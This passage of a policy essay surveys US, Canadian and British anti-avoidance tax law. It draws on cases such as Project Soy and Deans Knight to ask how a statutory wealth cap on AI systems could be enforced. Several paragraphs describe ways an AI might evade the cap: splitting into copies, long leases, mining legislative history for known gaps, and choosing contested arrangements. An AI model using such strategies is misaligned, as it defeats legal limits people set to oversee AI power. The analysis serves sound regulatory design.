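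The IRS also pursued the firms that sold the shelters. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had sold Son of BOSS and similar shelters. According to the Department of Justice, these generated more than $11 billion in false losses over six years and earned KPMG at least $115 million in fees. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) announced that the firm had admitted criminal wrongdoing. Accounting Today's *KPMG settles tax shelter case* reports that KPMG also had to close its tax practice for wealthy individuals.

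Prosecutors had less success with the people involved. A judge dismissed the charges against 13 defendants because prosecutors had pressed KPMG to stop paying their lawyers. A jury later convicted three others.

KPMG's staff lied, so the case is an imperfect guide to an AI that files honest accounts. But they lied partly because of the economic substance doctrine. Investors could use *Helmer* to argue for the high basis without making a false statement. To get past the doctrine, though, they also had to appear to expect a profit, so promoters added small investments for show and opinion letters described profit motives that the clients didn't have. The doctrine made honest avoidance harder, and the lies gave prosecutors a criminal case. An AI that refused to lie would have had to drop the plan or defend it without claiming a profit motive.

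### The test Congress wrote in 2010

Courts applied the doctrine differently for decades. Jones (2025) recounts in *Patel v. Commissioner* that some required a transaction to have both a real economic effect and a purpose besides saving tax, some accepted either one, and others weighed several factors.

In 2010 Congress settled that disagreement with section 7701(o) of the tax code, which requires a transaction to pass both tests. The transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it besides that tax. The Son of BOSS investor would fail both tests, since she risked $200,000 on options only to save $3.96 million.

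Congress added a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, which doubles if the taxpayer didn't adequately disclose the transaction. Good faith is no defence once the transaction has failed the test, and *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) reports that practitioners therefore call the penalty "strict liability".

Promoters used to sell shelters with an opinion letter, in which a law firm wrote that the plan should work, and the letter often protected the buyer from penalties. In 2009 an appeals court ruled that two Texas lawyers who had used the loan version of Son of BOSS should lose the tax benefit but pay no penalty, because they had relied in good faith on professional advice. That defence would fail under the 2010 penalty, so promoters can no longer offer that protection with such shelters.

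Congress did not settle when the economic substance doctrine applies. Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and courts must decide relevance as if the section didn't exist. But before 2010 no court had used the word "relevant" in deciding whether to apply the doctrine.

The doctrine needs some limit, because many lawful choices would fail its test. A company may borrow money instead of selling shares purely to reduce its tax, and Congress offers credits to attract investors to projects that would otherwise lose money. If the doctrine applied to everything, the IRS could take back benefits that Congress meant to give. Courts in two recent cases disagreed about where the limit lies.

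### An eye surgeon's insurance companies

Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, owned several medical businesses and set up a "captive", an insurance company that insures its owner's businesses. A small insurer could choose to pay tax only on its investment income if its premiums didn't exceed $1.2 million a year. Patel's businesses could therefore deduct the premiums they paid to his insurer, and the insurer would owe no tax on them.

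The limit became a target for premiums. Patel's assistant asked in an email "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". The actuary changed the premiums on request and never priced a client's policies above $1.2 million. Over four years the businesses paid the captives just over $4.5 million. The businesses also kept their ordinary insurance, which covered many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year.

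Just over half of each captive's premiums went to a reinsurer, which returned much of the money within a year. As with the Thiel shares, the plan depended on a price that outsiders couldn't easily check, in this case the price of insurance against unusual risks.

In 2024 the Tax Court disallowed Patel's captive insurance deductions because the arrangement wasn't insurance. In November 2025 it used the economic substance doctrine only to decide on penalties. Judge Jones held that a court must separately decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying its two-part test. She looked at how courts had treated similar transactions before 2010 and found the doctrine relevant because they had applied it to captive insurance. Patel's arrangement failed both parts of the test.

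The penalty was 40 per cent of the unpaid tax for two of the four years. For 2014 it was roughly $194,000 on about $484,000. The IRS lost the economic substance penalty for the first year because its agent hadn't obtained a supervisor's approval, as the law requires. Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that the court followed the same approach in another captive case in May 2026.

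### Project Soy

The other case tests the doctrine on a plan designed for one company with advisers in America and Europe. Liberty Global, an American telecommunications group with a British parent, wanted to sell that parent its stake in Telenet, a Belgian business. The sale would produce a taxable gain of $2.4 billion.

The 2017 tax act let American companies receive dividends from foreign subsidiaries tax-free, because a companion tax would normally have reached the subsidiaries' profits already. But the companion tax applied only if an American shareholder owned the subsidiary on the last day of its tax year, so profits could escape it if the subsidiary was sold before then. Another rule treated the gain on selling a subsidiary as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's profits, so that part of the gain could also be tax-free.

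So Liberty Global needed Telenet's holding company to have large profits, and needed to sell it before the year ended. The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) sets out the plan, which the company code-named Project Soy and carried out over four days in December 2018:

1. Telenet's operating company reduced its recorded capital by about $4.6 billion, so that it owed this amount to the holding company above it.
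2. The holding company bought a financing business from the operating company for $4. The financing business had lent money to the operating company.
3. The operating company changed its legal form. American tax law had treated it as a branch of the holding company and ignored debts between them. It now became a separate company for tax purposes, and those debts suddenly existed. Together, the first three steps gave the holding company $4.8 billion of profits on paper.
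4. Liberty Global's subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to the British parent for a $3.2 billion IOU.

The group treated its entire $2.4 billion gain as a tax-free dividend and sued for a refund of almost $110 million. It admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax, but argued that the economic substance doctrine wasn't relevant.

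In June 2019 the Treasury had tried to close this gap with a specific regulation, retroactive to the start of 2018, but a district court struck it down because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The government then had to rely on the economic substance doctrine, and on 21 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit ruled two to one in its favor. Judge Murphy wrote that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress didn't intend. In August the court refused to rehear the case, with three of its twelve judges dissenting.

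Murphy's approach depends on what Congress intended, while Jones's depends on what earlier courts did. The difference matters most for new arrangements. A planner who had read every case could design something unlike all of them and then argue, under *Patel*, that the doctrine had never covered such an arrangement. The argument might fail, because Jones also wrote that courts keep their flexibility to apply the doctrine in new settings.

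### Whether judges should override the text

Judge Eid argued carefully against doing so in her *Liberty Global* dissent. In her view, the doctrine helps a court interpret words that refer to economic facts. A deduction for a "loss" requires a real loss, and one for an "owner" requires real ownership. Where Congress has made the result depend on something else, such as the date of a sale, a court has no economic fact to test. She pointed out that the government would have taxed Telenet's December profits if the sale had come after the year ended, so it could hardly call the same profits artificial when the sale came on 28 December.

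Eid also thought the majority had given the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked. The National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, compares the IRS's approach to "I know it when I see it". The strict penalty makes an unclear standard more harmful. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports one business group's argument that companies following express provisions in good faith could face penalties without fair notice of the standard.

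Murphy relied partly on the observation in a 2010 congressional report that a tax system made only of rules can't give the right answer for every transaction someone might invent. Liberty Global argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to some of its steps, such as organising a company, because they were ordinary business choices. Murphy reasoned that if an ordinary step were enough to avoid the doctrine, advisers would put one into every plan. He therefore judged the four steps together, as section 7701(o) allows.

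Eid is persuasive about the need for a limit, but not about Project Soy. The December profits may well have been real enough to tax. But Congress made dividends tax-free on the understanding that the companion tax would usually reach the profits behind them, and Liberty Global used profits that had escaped it. The company didn't try to show on appeal that Congress had wanted this result. Murphy distinguished the Benensons' victory in *Summa Holdings* on the ground that Congress had expressly authorised their export company to make payments without substance.

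Project Soy took professionals about six months and 16 drafts. An AI might produce such a plan in an hour, and the failed regulation shows that a rule written quickly to block it may not work.

Eid's concern about competing aims applies less to a wealth cap, because a cap has one main aim. Her concern about fair notice applies more, because a standard with a strict penalty would deter an AI that meant to obey as well as one that didn't.

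### Speed, detection and deterrence

The government won all four disputes, but slowly:

| Plan | Carried out | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory's reorganisation | September 1928 | Supreme Court ruling, January 1935 | 6 years |
| Son of BOSS | From about late 1999 | Most known investors had settled by March 2005 | 5 years |
| Patel's captives | From 2013 (first year in dispute) | Penalty ruling, November 2025 | 12 years |
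| Project Soy | December 2018 | Rehearing refused, August 2026 | Nearly 8 years |

Interest makes up for much of the delay in tax cases, but it would do so less well for a wealth cap. Suppose an AI gets around its cap by $40 million and earns 15 per cent a year on the excess. After seven years it has about $106 million. If the authority then takes back the $40 million plus 7 per cent annual interest, it collects about $64 million and leaves the AI with $42 million. The authority could demand all the growth instead, but it couldn't undo whatever influence the AI had gained from controlling the money.

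The mass-marketed shelters were easier to detect than they look, because a promoter had to approach clients, a law firm had to write the opinions, and a bank had to supply the options or the loans. One investigation could therefore expose hundreds of buyers. The IRS's *Strong Response to “Son of Boss” Settlement Initiative* reports that the agency found at least 500 undisclosed Son of BOSS transactions in 2004 alone, and it credits investor lists from promoters. KPMG tried to withhold documents by falsely claiming legal privilege, but the government defeated those claims in court. The lawyer who set up Patel's captives had other clients, and the IRS was already examining several of their companies when Patel formed his second captive.

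Liberty Global's Project Soy had no mass-market promoter. It reached court because the company openly claimed a refund and sued for it. The public record is therefore biased towards plans that many people bought or that one company was willing to defend. Nobody knows how many one-off plans the IRS has missed.

An AI that designs its own arrangements would need no promoter or opinion letter, and there would be no other buyers who might expose it. But if many AI holders ran on the same model, they might well arrive at the same plan, and a regulator who found it once could search everyone's accounts for it. A legislature could also require AI developers to keep records of the structures their systems recommend, much as promoters must keep lists of buyers. This requirement would help less against an AI that used an unusual plan only once, unless somebody read its logs.

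The evidence on deterrence is mixed. In 2003 a Senate inquiry published a memo in which a KPMG partner advised against registering an earlier shelter. The partner expected an average fee of $360,000 per deal and a penalty of at most $31,000. KPMG eventually paid $456 million, about four times its fees from the shelters. That is a much better deterrent, but it came only after years of sales.

Buyers still have fairly weak incentives to avoid tax shelters. If a plan to save $1 million in tax fails, the buyer owes a $200,000 penalty. Ignoring fees and interest, the buyer comes out ahead on average unless the chance of failure is above 83 per cent, or 71 per cent at the higher penalty rate. Patel's nephew, a tax lawyer, warned him in 2015 that captives would probably attract more scrutiny. Patel formed the second captive the next year, knowing about the IRS examinations.

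### What the test would miss

The economic substance test works best on circular deals like the year-end repayment, in which money or paper ends up where it started. It would be much less useful against the twenty-year lease on a data centre, because the AI gains the use of a building it needs, the investor takes a real risk on the property, and both have a business reason for the deal.

The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978). A bank wanted a new headquarters, but banking rules kept it from financing the building directly, so an outside company bought the building and leased it to the bank. The Court accepted the deal for tax purposes, partly because "business or regulatory realities" (quoted in Jones) had encouraged it. Avoiding the banking restriction counted in the parties' favour because the restriction had nothing to do with tax.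 The test for a wealth cap would therefore have to be whether the AI had a substantial purpose apart from avoiding the cap.

Even that change might not catch five copies with genuinely separate businesses, unless a court decided that the legislature meant to limit what they control together.

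## Canada's general anti-avoidance rule against a bright-line test

American judges developed the economic substance doctrine, but in Canada Parliament wrote the standard itself. The Canadian standard also differs in substance, because it depends on whether the result of a plan defeats the reason for the rule the taxpayer relied on. It can therefore cover plans that involve real investors and a real business, such as the one in Canada's leading recent case.

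### Section 245

In 1984 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to read a business purpose test into the tax law. The government was already losing revenue to tax plans that obeyed the law's wording, according to the court's 2023 decision in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada*. Corporate tax revenue for 1985–86 was $1.2 billion below the forecast (Canadian amounts here and below are in Canadian dollars), and officials blamed this largely on companies' unexpected use of old losses. Each time officials discovered a plan, Parliament passed a specific rule against it. In 1987 the government admitted that such rules made the law more complex, sometimes created new loopholes and came too late for deals already done.

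Parliament responded with section 245 of the Income Tax Act, a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR). It applies to transactions from 13 September 1988 onwards, according to *The Supreme Court of Canada and the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*. In its first ruling on the section, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005), the court set out three questions:

1. Did the taxpayer get a tax benefit, such as a lower bill, a later one or a bigger refund?
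2. Was there an avoidance transaction? Until 2024, a transaction escaped the rule if its primary purpose was something other than the tax benefit.
3. Did the transaction abuse the provisions that the taxpayer relied on?

Someone who puts savings into a retirement account to reduce their tax gets a tax benefit and probably has no other main purpose. But Parliament created the accounts so that people would do this, so there is no abuse. The taxpayer has to disprove the first two points, while the government has to prove abuse. The abuse must be clear, and if it isn't, the taxpayer wins. (Britain's later rule asks instead whether anyone could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable.)

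Canada Trustco, a mortgage company, won its case on the third question. It had bought truck trailers for about $120 million and leased them to an intermediary, which leased them back to the original owner. Bennett Jones' *The Duke Lives Court Finally Rules on GAAR* reports that the original owner prepaid $116 million of rent, which went on deposit to secure the payments owed to Canada Trustco. The company took almost no risk on the trailers but claimed $98 million of deductions for their cost.

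A deal this circular would have been vulnerable under the American test. The Canadian court allowed the deductions because Parliament had based them on an asset's "cost", a word with a settled meaning, and the judges declined to reinterpret it as the amount the buyer had at risk. On the same day, in *Mathew v. Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada (2005) denied deductions to investors who had used a partnership to claim someone else's losses.

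### A company with nothing left but its losses

Canadian companies may deduct a past loss from their profits for up to 20 years. A failing company with large losses can't use the deduction, but a profitable buyer could. Section 111(5) therefore provides that once a person or group acquires control of a company, the company can deduct its old losses only if it carries on the business that lost the money, and only from the income of that business or a similar one. Courts had long applied a well-known bright-line test, under which "control" meant owning enough shares to elect most of the directors.

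At the end of 2007 Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug research company, had about $90 million of unused losses and other tax deductions and credits, but very little cash. Its finance chief told the board that it could get 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar for them, or up to $4 million. Selling the company outright would have triggered section 111(5), so its advisers worked out another way:

1. Forbes's shareholders exchanged their shares for shares in a new parent company, Newco. Forbes then moved its assets and debts to Newco.
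2. Matco, a venture capital firm, paid about $3 million for a loan note that it could convert into 35 per cent of Forbes's voting shares and all of its non-voting shares. Together these made up 79 per cent of the company's equity, but Newco kept 65 per cent of the votes.
3. Matco guaranteed Newco at least $800,000 for its remaining shares, payable even if no chance to sell them came up.
4. Matco had a year to find Forbes a new business. In the meantime Forbes needed Matco's consent to issue shares, pay dividends, borrow money or sign contracts. It could do nothing else except consider Matco's proposal.
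5. Matco found a fund manager, Deans Knight Capital Management, that wanted to buy corporate debt cheaply during the financial crisis. Forbes changed its name to Deans Knight Income Corporation and sold $100 million of new shares to the public in March 2009.

Matco's stake was then worth more than $4 million. In April it bought Newco's remaining shares for the guaranteed $800,000. By then the new shares had reduced the old shares' combined portion of the company's value to about a twentieth, so the purchase didn't give Matco control. From 2009 to 2012 the company used nearly $65 million of Forbes's old deductions, which would have saved about $19.5 million in tax at an assumed rate of 30 per cent.

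A contract that every shareholder signs can count as part of a company's constitution, and Matco's veto rights might then have given it formal control. To avoid this, the advisers also arranged for Matco's managing director to buy 100 shares through a separate holding company, which did not sign the contract.

### How the majority found the rule's purpose

The tax authority disallowed the deductions. The company won in the Tax Court in 2019 but lost on appeal in 2021. In May 2023, 14 years after the share sale, the Supreme Court ruled against it by seven to one. The fund had begun to wind up in its fifth year, as planned. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sides agreed that nobody had formally acquired control and that the purpose was to save tax, so the judges had to decide only whether the plan was abusive.

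Justice Rowe, writing for the majority, distinguished how a provision works from why Parliament enacted it. The wording mostly describes how the provision works. To find out why Parliament enacted it, a court looks at the provision's text, its place in the statute and its history. Judges may not use their own ideas about good tax policy.

Section 111(5) restricts the use of losses most severely when both the controlling shareholder and the business have changed. Rowe inferred from this text that Parliament cared whether the company was still, in effect, the same taxpayer.

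The rest of the statute supported this. Parliament lets people carry losses forward so that someone with a bad year followed by a good one isn't taxed more heavily than someone with a steady income. That purpose gives no reason to help someone else who never had the bad year. Parliament had also widened the voting test to count some people who only had a right to acquire shares, and narrowed it to ignore some transfers between relatives. Neither change would make much sense if formal voting control were all that mattered.

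The history is the most convincing part. The original rule of 1958 applied when more than half the shares went to people who had owned none at the end of the previous tax year. A commentator soon pointed out that a buyer could avoid it by buying a single share before the year ended. In 1963 Parliament switched to a test of control, and the finance minister repeated the 1958 complaint that people were trafficking in the shares of defunct companies for their losses.

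Rowe concluded that Parliament wanted to stop new shareholders from taking over a company to use its losses against the income of a different business. Voting control was a "rough proxy" for such a takeover. It was still a sensible choice, because a test of actual influence would have caught harmless cases, such as a struggling company whose strict loan terms made it dependent on its lender.

The court then compared the result of the plan with this purpose. Forbes had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only the tax deductions connected it to its past. Matco had a say in who sat on the board and a veto over nearly everything the company did. Forbes could in theory have refused Matco's proposal, but Newco would have lost the $800,000 when it badly needed money. Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control, so the plan was abusive.

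Both lower courts had described the purpose as preventing a change of "effective" or "actual" control. Rowe thought this was a mistake because it replaced one legal test with another without explaining the purpose of either. A second test would also have given planners a second boundary to work around.

### Justice Côté's dissent

Justice Côté thought Parliament had chosen a bright line on purpose. In 1988, the year the GAAR took effect, Parliament added a test of actual influence to the tax act and applied it to some provisions, but kept the voting test in section 111(5). Parliament plainly knew that people could gain influence over a company by contract, and Côté argued that a legislature that leaves a known gap open probably intends it.

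The court had reasoned this way two years earlier. In *Alta Energy* (2021), it let a Luxembourg company with few real ties to Luxembourg use a tax treaty exemption, because Canada had knowingly left the exemption without safeguards to attract investment. Côté thought it wrong to punish taxpayers for using a gap that Parliament had left open.

She also denied that Matco had anything equivalent to control. An outside contract does not take away a majority shareholder's power to vote, while a court can order a company to obey its own constitution. The Tax Court had heard the witnesses and believed Forbes's finance chief, who testified that Newco thought it was free to refuse Matco's offer for its shares. It also found that Matco only arranged the deal and didn't use the losses itself. On those facts the abuse was unclear at best, and the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt.

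Côté's last objection was about the effect on other investors. People who put money into a struggling company often ask for board seats and vetoes. Under the voting test, they could count their shares to know whether they controlled the company. Now they have to guess how many rights add up to "functional equivalence", which she said has no known boundaries. Some will decide not to invest, and companies they might have rescued will close.

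The majority had a fairly good answer to this. The voting test still decides the matter for anyone who isn't mainly trying to save tax, and an investor who keeps the old business going faces little risk. Parliament's preference for votes over influence also doesn't imply that it wanted to let people sell losses by contract. But Côté was right that the majority left the boundary unclear. Rowe listed many features of the deal without indicating which ones it could have dropped to avoid being abusive. York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023) reads the ruling broadly and concludes that the GAAR will probably apply whenever someone achieves the functional equivalent of what a provision aims to prevent.

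Côté's disagreement with the majority was about which of the court's earlier cases this one resembled:

| Case | Fixed test | What the court thought it was for | Abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Canada Trustco* (2005) | Deductions depend on an asset's cost | Letting owners deduct what they paid | No |
| *Alta Energy* (2021) | Treaty exempts residents of Luxembourg | Attracting investment, even through companies with few ties there | No |
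| *Deans Knight* (2023) | Restriction applies when voting control changes hands | Stopping outsiders from using a company's losses | Yes |

### Wins and losses

The government has apparently not published a count of the GAAR cases it has won, though it has listed those it lost. The Department of Finance Canada's 2022 consultation paper, *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, reports that auditors considered using the GAAR in about 1,600 cases between 1988 and March 2021. They applied it in more than 1,300, in about half of them only as a fallback argument. Over the last six of those years, they used it in assessing $4.1 billion of tax, though the government expected to collect less than that.

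After *Canada Trustco*, courts decided 24 times that the rule did not apply. In six cases the tax benefit requirement was not met, in seven the judges found no avoidance transaction, and in 11 they found no abuse. The paper says only that the government won "a significant proportion" of its court cases, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. In late 2023 the Federal Court of Appeal followed *Deans Knight* and reversed one of the 24 decisions, which concerned MMV Capital Partners' old losses.

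Court results would be an incomplete measure of the GAAR's effect. The department believes the GAAR stops many plans before anyone carries them out, which is plausible, but those plans are hard to count.

### The 2024 amendments

Officials still thought the GAAR was too weak. Bennett Jones' *Budget 2023 Proposes Significant Amendments To Canada's General Anti-Avoidance Rule* reports that the government proposed changes in its budget of 28 March 2023. This was two months before the government won *Deans Knight*. Parliament passed the changes in 2024, and they are now part of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985).

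The second of the three questions is now much easier for the government, because a transaction counts as avoidance if the tax benefit was "one of the main purposes", even if another purpose mattered more. The department's paper illustrates the problem with the old test using a case about the retailer Loblaw. A Tax Court judge thought Loblaw had misused a tax provision, but found that its main purpose was to make money from investments in a low-tax country, so the GAAR couldn't apply. Avoiding foreign tax was one of the other purposes that counted in Loblaw's favour.

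Another change, made in response to *Canada Trustco*, is that a significant lack of economic substance now "tends to indicate" abuse. Signs that a transaction lacks substance include money that moves in a circle and an expected tax benefit larger than the expected profit. Parliament did not make such transactions automatically abusive, because some tax breaks it wants people to use would fail the test. The change might not have made much difference in *Deans Knight*, where investors really did put $100 million into risky corporate debt.

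A new preamble states that the rule should balance the tax system's fairness against taxpayers' need for certainty, and should not deny benefits that Parliament contemplated. The department had also considered stating that the GAAR covers plans whether or not Parliament foresaw them. The enacted section omits this, although the majority in *Deans Knight* had already said much the same.

Until 2024, someone who lost a GAAR case usually paid only the tax they had tried to avoid, plus interest and professional fees. Officials kept finding plans that achieved the same results as ones the courts had already rejected. The amendments therefore added a penalty of 25 per cent of the tax. The penalty does not apply if the taxpayer disclosed the plan under the reporting rules, or reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about a nearly identical plan. Officials also got three more years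 to reassess a return, unless the taxpayer had disclosed the plan.

Canada's 25 per cent penalty is hardly a stronger deterrent than the basic American penalty of 20 per cent. Ignoring fees and interest, a plan still saves money on average unless it has more than an 80 per cent chance of failing. The penalty probably does more to encourage disclosure, which is little burden to an honest taxpayer and shows officials where to look.

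Practitioners objected to most of this. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) complained that the government had never named a case that it lost, should have won and would win under the new wording, and called the changes "something of a solution in search of a problem". That is a little unfair, given what the paper says about Loblaw, though the paper avoids saying that the judges got that case wrong. The law firm Osler (2022) thought the changes were disproportionate to the government's concerns and would make tax planning less predictable. The Tax Executives Institute (2023), which represents companies' in-house tax staff, argued that a separate penalty was unnecessary and that any penalty should require serious fault. The enacted penalty does not require it, so someone who honestly misjudges what a court will find abusive can still owe the penalty if they didn't disclose the transaction.

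The amendments added economic substance as a sign of abuse but otherwise kept the courts' basic method. According to TaxPage (2026), a tax law firm's site, auditors and judges still use the method from *Canada Trustco* in every case under the rule.

### Giving a court something to work with

A legislature could add a rule like section 245 to the $10 million clause without changing the number. An AI that owned $9 million and had arranged nothing to avoid the cap could tell from the number alone that it complied. If an AI had split its business among five copies, a court would ask whether the result defeated the cap's purpose.

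The one-sentence clause gives no reason for the cap, and the reason can decide a case such as the twenty-year lease on the data centre. If the aim was to limit how much money an AI could spend on political influence, the lease does little harm, since the AI can't sell the building to fund a campaign. If the aim was to limit how much computing power an AI controls, the lease defeats it almost completely. A judge would have to search the legislative debates for the aim, and might find that legislators were evenly split between the two.

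The legislature could avoid this by writing the purpose into the statute. The Department of Finance considered doing so for Canadian tax law and noted that Australia already includes such statements in its main income tax act. It worried that general statements would be hard to apply to particular facts and that detailed ones would take enormous work. The work is a serious problem for a tax code with thousands of provisions, but much less so for a single cap. Even so, a stated aim of limiting "the power of any one AI" wouldn't settle whether five copies are one AI, and if the legislature never decided that, a court would have no purpose to find on that question.

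An AI planner could also search every draft, committee report and rejected amendment for gaps that legislators had noticed but not closed. If a committee had discussed counting leases and dropped the idea, the AI could cite *Alta Energy* and argue that the legislature had knowingly allowed leases to go uncounted. The same reasoning would probably protect most of the American farm partnerships, since Congress knew about their method and did not prohibit it.

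## Britain's anti-avoidance rule and what tax gaps measure

Britain adopted a general anti-avoidance rule in 2013, 25 years after Canada adopted a broader one. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), publishes a yearly estimate of how much tax goes unpaid and why, with a separate figure for avoidance. That figure is less useful for judging whether the rule works than it seems, partly because it misses much of the avoidance that succeeds.

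### From the Duke's gardener to Ramsay's loans

In the early 1930s the Duke of Westminster could deduct regular payments he was bound by deed to make from his taxable income, but not his gardener's wages. So he signed a deed promising the gardener a weekly sum for several years. His solicitors wrote to the gardener, saying that he could still claim full wages on top but that they expected him not to.

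In 1935 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled four to one for the Duke in a case cited as *Duke of Westminster* (1936). The majority held that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and that a court must tax a payment according to its legal form. Four months earlier, the US Supreme Court had ruled against Evelyn Gregory.

British planners relied on the Duke's case for decades. By the 1970s promoters were selling schemes in which each step was legally genuine but the steps together achieved nothing except a tax loss. W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company with a taxable gain from selling land, bought one:

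1. Ramsay bought shares in another company and made it two equal loans at 11 per cent interest.
2. It used a right in the loan contracts to cut the interest on one loan to zero and raise the interest on the other to 22 per cent.
3. The second loan was now worth far more, so Ramsay sold it at a profit. It claimed that the profit was tax-free because the law exempted gains on ordinary debts.
4. The borrower's shares had lost most of their value because it owed so much interest. Ramsay claimed the fall as a loss to set against its gain on the land.

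In *Ramsay* (1981), a planned series of steps produced a profit and a loss that cancelled out, apart from fees. The House of Lords looked at the steps together and decided that a loss which appears and disappears within one planned operation isn't the kind of loss the tax law covers.

*Ramsay* weakened the Duke's precedent but didn't give judges a general power to stop avoidance. In 2004 the House of Lords let a Barclays company deduct the cost of an Irish gas pipeline that it had bought and leased back to the seller, although most of the money went round in a circle. Parliament had allowed the deduction to anyone who spent money on equipment for a trade, and the company had done so. A year later the Supreme Court of Canada reasoned in much the same way about Canada Trustco's trailers.

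Mondaq's *Explainaway Statutory Interpretation* (2011) discusses a case about paired derivatives that shows the same limit. The deals had no commercial purpose and followed a fixed plan, but the judges still could not ignore the gains and losses on each one.

The principle can also help taxpayers. RPC's *Tribunal accepts taxpayers' Ramsay argument and allows their appeals* describes a failed scheme in which investors had apparently received licence fees. HMRC wanted to tax the fees as income. The tribunal looked at the whole scheme, saw that the money had moved in a circle, and found no income to tax. Judge Sutton had complained in the Benenson case that the American tax authority never used its version of the doctrine to lower anyone's tax, but in Britain, at least, taxpayers can use it themselves.

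Tax planners have used specific anti-avoidance rules in new avoidance schemes. In a case that Burges Salmon (2016) reports, a partnership bought the rights to dividends on shares that someone else owned. An old anti-avoidance rule taxed the seller of such rights on the dividends, to stop people from selling their income to someone who paid less tax. The partnership argued that the dividends were therefore not its taxable income, but that it could still deduct what it had paid for them. The tribunal ruled against the partnership, partly because taxpayers could not use an anti-avoidance provision to avoid tax.

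### The double reasonableness test

The government asked Graham Aaronson, a leading tax barrister, to study whether Britain needed a general anti-avoidance rule. In 2011 he recommended a narrow one, aimed at the most artificial schemes. Parliament enacted it in the Finance Act 2013 as the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR).

The rule applies only if a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. HMRC must then prove that the arrangement was abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks an arrangement unreasonable must still let it stand if others could reasonably disagree.

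Judges must consider whether the results fit the policy of the law, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the planner meant to exploit a shortcoming in the rules. According to HMRC's guidance, Parliament has rejected the old idea, associated with the Duke's case, that taxpayers may use any lawful means to cut their tax.

Britain's double reasonableness test might have produced a different result in *Deans Knight*. The Canadian Tax Court judge and Justice Côté both thought the sale of Forbes's tax losses was within the law. Under the British test, the company could have used their opinions as evidence that a reasonable person could accept the plan. That might not have been enough, because the judges were considering a different legal question, but disagreement among experts helps a taxpayer more in Britain than in Canada.

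An AI planner could exploit this by choosing arrangements that experts disagree about. If the AI started five copies of itself just before reaching its cap and directed them all, the arrangement might easily fail the test. The twenty-year lease on a data centre would be a much harder case, since businesses lease property all the time and many sensible people would see nothing wrong with it.

HMRC can't apply the rule until it has asked an independent advisory panel of respected tax professionals for an opinion. Tax Journal points out that this matters only for arrangements that otherwise obey the law, since HMRC can challenge the rest directly. The panel's opinions don't bind anyone, but a tribunal must take them into account.

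The panel published its first opinion in August 2017, on a scheme that rewarded employees with gold. The tax code covers many rewards that reach employees through trusts and other third parties. Tax Journal's *GAAR panel's first ruling* (2017) explains that the scheme relied on a difference between two neighbouring subsections of the code. One applied only if the arrangement had no connection with tax avoidance, while the other lacked that condition. The panel concluded that the planners had set out to exploit a shortcoming in complicated anti-avoidance law and had not acted reasonably.

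A machine could easily search a tax code for missing conditions like this one by comparing every pair of similar clauses. The opinion suggests that a standard can deal with some of the gaps a machine would find, because the panel treated this gap as evidence of abuse instead of as permission.

Most of the panel's published opinions have gone against the taxpayer. Tribunals have decided very few cases under the rule, so nobody knows how far judges will follow the panel, especially on less artificial plans.

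Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses under the GAAR can owe a penalty of 60 per cent of the tax. Ignoring fees and interest, a plan would still save money on average if its chance of failing was below 62.5 per cent. The equivalent threshold in Canada is 80 per cent. But the taxpayer can escape the penalty by giving up the tax advantage before HMRC refers the case to the panel. A planner can therefore use a scheme, wait to see whether HMRC notices, and withdraw if it does.

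### Disclosure and early payment

HMRC had other tools against tax avoidance by 2013. Since August 2004, promoters have had to tell it about schemes with certain features, known as hallmarks. HMRC gives each scheme a number, which users must put on their tax returns.

Tax Research UK's *HMRC's failure* (2012) cites a report by Britain's public auditor that showed the number of avoidance schemes in use rising. The critic who runs the site considered this one of the clearest signs that HMRC was failing. The rise suggests that disclosure alone did not stop avoidance. But the count is a poor measure of how much avoidance there is, because disclosures can also increase when more promoters obey the disclosure rules.

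The wording of a hallmark can matter as much as the wording of a tax. Thousands of British landlords own rental property personally and would pay less tax if a company owned it. The advice firm Property118 and Cotswold Barristers helped landlords transfer their businesses to companies while keeping the mortgages in their own names. HMRC said the firms should have disclosed the scheme. Tax Policy Associates (2026) reports that a tribunal ruled against HMRC in August 2026. The hallmark applied only if tax was "the" main purpose, and the landlords had two main purposes, getting a tax relief and avoiding refinancing their mortgages.

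The ruling means only that the firms didn't have to report the scheme, not that the scheme saves tax. It was probably HMRC's first defeat on the substance of a disclosure dispute. Canada's Parliament changed its GAAR in 2024 to prevent a similar problem, and the British GAAR has always covered arrangements where saving tax is "one of" the main purposes. An AI can find a second purpose for almost anything, so a disclosure rule for AI holders would need the wider "one of" wording.

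In 2014 Parliament reduced the benefit of delaying payment in tax avoidance disputes. HMRC no longer has to wait for a court to decide whether a disclosed scheme works before demanding the disputed tax from people who used it. They usually have 90 days to pay and can't appeal against the demand itself, but they get the money back with interest if they win. These demands brought in about £3 billion in roughly two years.

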